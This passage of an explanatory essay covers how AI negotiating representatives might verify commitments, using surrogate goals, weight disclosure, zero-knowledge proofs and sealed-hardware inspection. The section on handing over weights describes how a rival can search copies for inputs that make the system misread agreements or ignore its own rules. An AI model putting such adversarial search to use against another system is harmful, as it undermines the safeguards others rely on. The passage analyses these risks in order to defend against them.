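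Surrogate goals apply a similar idea to threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* reports that Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016 and that Tobias Baumann first published a post about them in 2017. For example, the representative's designers might make it care about a worthless rock as much as it cares about a city, and give in to threats against either equally often. If the rock is slightly easier to destroy, a rival should threaten the rock. The rival can extract as much as before, but if it carries out the threat, humans lose only a rock. This works only if the rival can verify that the representative responds to both threats in the same way, so here a readable policy protects humans. The designers also have to prevent the representative from sacrificing cities to guard the rock.

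### Handing over the weights

A rival that holds the representative's weights can look for any kind of failure, including inputs that make the system misread an agreement or ignore its own rules. It can test copies on its own machines without the representative noticing. The copies don't remember earlier attempts unless the rival wants them to, so repeated attempts can't make them suspicious.

A rival that can read the representative's policy can search it for failures. Suppose the representative behaves badly on one input in a billion, which might never matter in ordinary use. A rival that tests a million random inputs per second would find such an input in about 17 minutes on average, and a clever search would be faster. The rival could then present that input in the real negotiation. The parties therefore need to verify that the policy holds even on inputs chosen to make it fail, not just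 on typical ones.

Fixing a flaw after handing over the weights is also difficult. Rivals have to check any update again, and if they get the new weights for that check, they can resume searching for flaws. They also keep a working copy of a system about as capable as themselves, which they could retrain for their own purposes.

A small decision module reduces the exposure if the representative's side can reveal the module and keep the rest of the system closed, because the module has much less code to attack. The closed network still has to withstand the rival's messages, but the rival can't test them on a copy first.

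### Showing less

The representative's side could always refuse to say how its AI works, but, as Oesterheld told Filan, it would then give up the kind of cooperation that program games allow. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that conditional commitments may be impractical because agents have to reveal their strategies or source code.

Silence can also be revealing. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a standard result called unravelling. Suppose representatives keep their agreements 100%, 80% or 60% of the time, each type is equally common, and each can prove its own figure. If all stay silent, a rival assumes the average, 80%, so the most reliable type gains by proving its figure. The silent ones then average 70%, so the 80% type proves its figure too, and any representative that stays silent must be the 60% type. Unravelling can fail if disclosure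 takes resources, if the proof would expose something else, or if the rival isn't sure that the representative can prove anything.

#### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example involves that last problem. A strong country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose the other side gains 0.2 from a sneak attack on the weak point and loses 0.3 from an attack on the other place. Without an inspection, it has to guess, so it would lose 0.05 on average by attacking and doesn't attack. After an inspection, it can attack the weak point and gain 0.2 for certain. The strong country may therefore refuse the inspection and end up in a war that both sides would rather avoid.

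DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional programs, described earlier, avoid this problem. The inspectors' side still learns the weak point, but its program commits it not to attack there. A side whose program doesn't reciprocate learns nothing and faces punishment.

This method controls who learns the secret, and the partner may learn all of it. Each side therefore has to trust that the program it has read is the one running, and that the partner's other systems can't act on what that program learns. Disclosures also have to be impossible to fake. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems don't have these abilities.

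#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Canetti and colleagues use such proofs to replace Goethe's lawyer. The seller first publishes a string of numbers that fixes its selling rule, with a proof that the rule has certain properties. The buyer then says how much the item is worth to it. Finally, the seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the rule. The buyer never sees the rule, and the seller can't change it without being caught.

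A representative could prove that it will cooperate with any program that provably cooperates with it, while hiding the lowest offer it would accept. The rival would learn that the statement is true and see how the negotiation ends. The outcome can reveal a lot, since a representative that accepts 2 units shows that its minimum is no higher than 2.

Nobody has to trust a mediator or a chip, but the guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are hard and that neither side has extreme computing power, such as more than all the world's computers combined, an example Canetti and colleagues give. A superintelligence might have that much power or find a faster way to solve the problems. It could also store the messages and extract the secret years later.

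Zero-knowledge methods can also hide a proof of what a large network will do only if someone can find that proof. Existing systems for language models prove individual outputs, and some don't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that a proof system like Sable, which isn't zero-knowledge, would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can support at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

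#### Inspection inside sealed hardware

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) considers an inventor who has to reveal an idea to sell it, even though the buyer could then use it without paying. The paper proposes that each side send an AI agent into a sealed machine. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, the buyer's agent evaluates it, and the two bargain. If they agree, the machine releases the idea and the payment together, and if they don't, it deletes everything.

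Suppose the idea is worth 60 to the inventor alone and 100 with the buyer's investment. Without the machine, the inventor reveals nothing and gets 60. With it, the agents split the extra 40 equally, so the inventor gets 80 and the buyer 20.

A rival's inspector could examine the representative's weights inside a machine that releases only an agreed verdict. This suits large networks better than a zero-knowledge proof does, because the inspector can run tests and form a judgement without a proof. But both sides have to trust the hardware, and today's chips are not secure against an owner who tampers with them.

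Stephenson and colleagues account for imperfect hardware by splitting the secret among machines from several providers, so that a thief would have to corrupt more than one provider. In their model, the secret is safe if its value is below a threshold that depends on how many providers must collude, how likely they are to be caught and how large the penalty is. Above the threshold, revealing part of the secret is still better than revealing nothing. The weights of a representative that controls half a galaxy are probably worth more than any penalty a hardware provider could pay.

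The agents also have to respond sensibly to evidence that the machine is secure. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to answer an investor's questions about an invention and scored their disclosure from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told they had no protection and 0.45 when they were told they were in a sealed environment. A passed attestation raised it only to 0.47, and a failed one lowered it to 0.09. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed about 71% less after a passed attestation than when they were simply told the environment was sealed. The attestations were simulated, and a superintelligence could presumably evaluate a real one much better.

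The inspector's verdicts leak information even if the hardware is perfect. If the representative's lowest acceptable offer is somewhere between 0 and 10 units, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find it to within a hundredth of a unit. The two sides therefore have to agree on which questions the inspector may answer, and how many, before the inspection begins.
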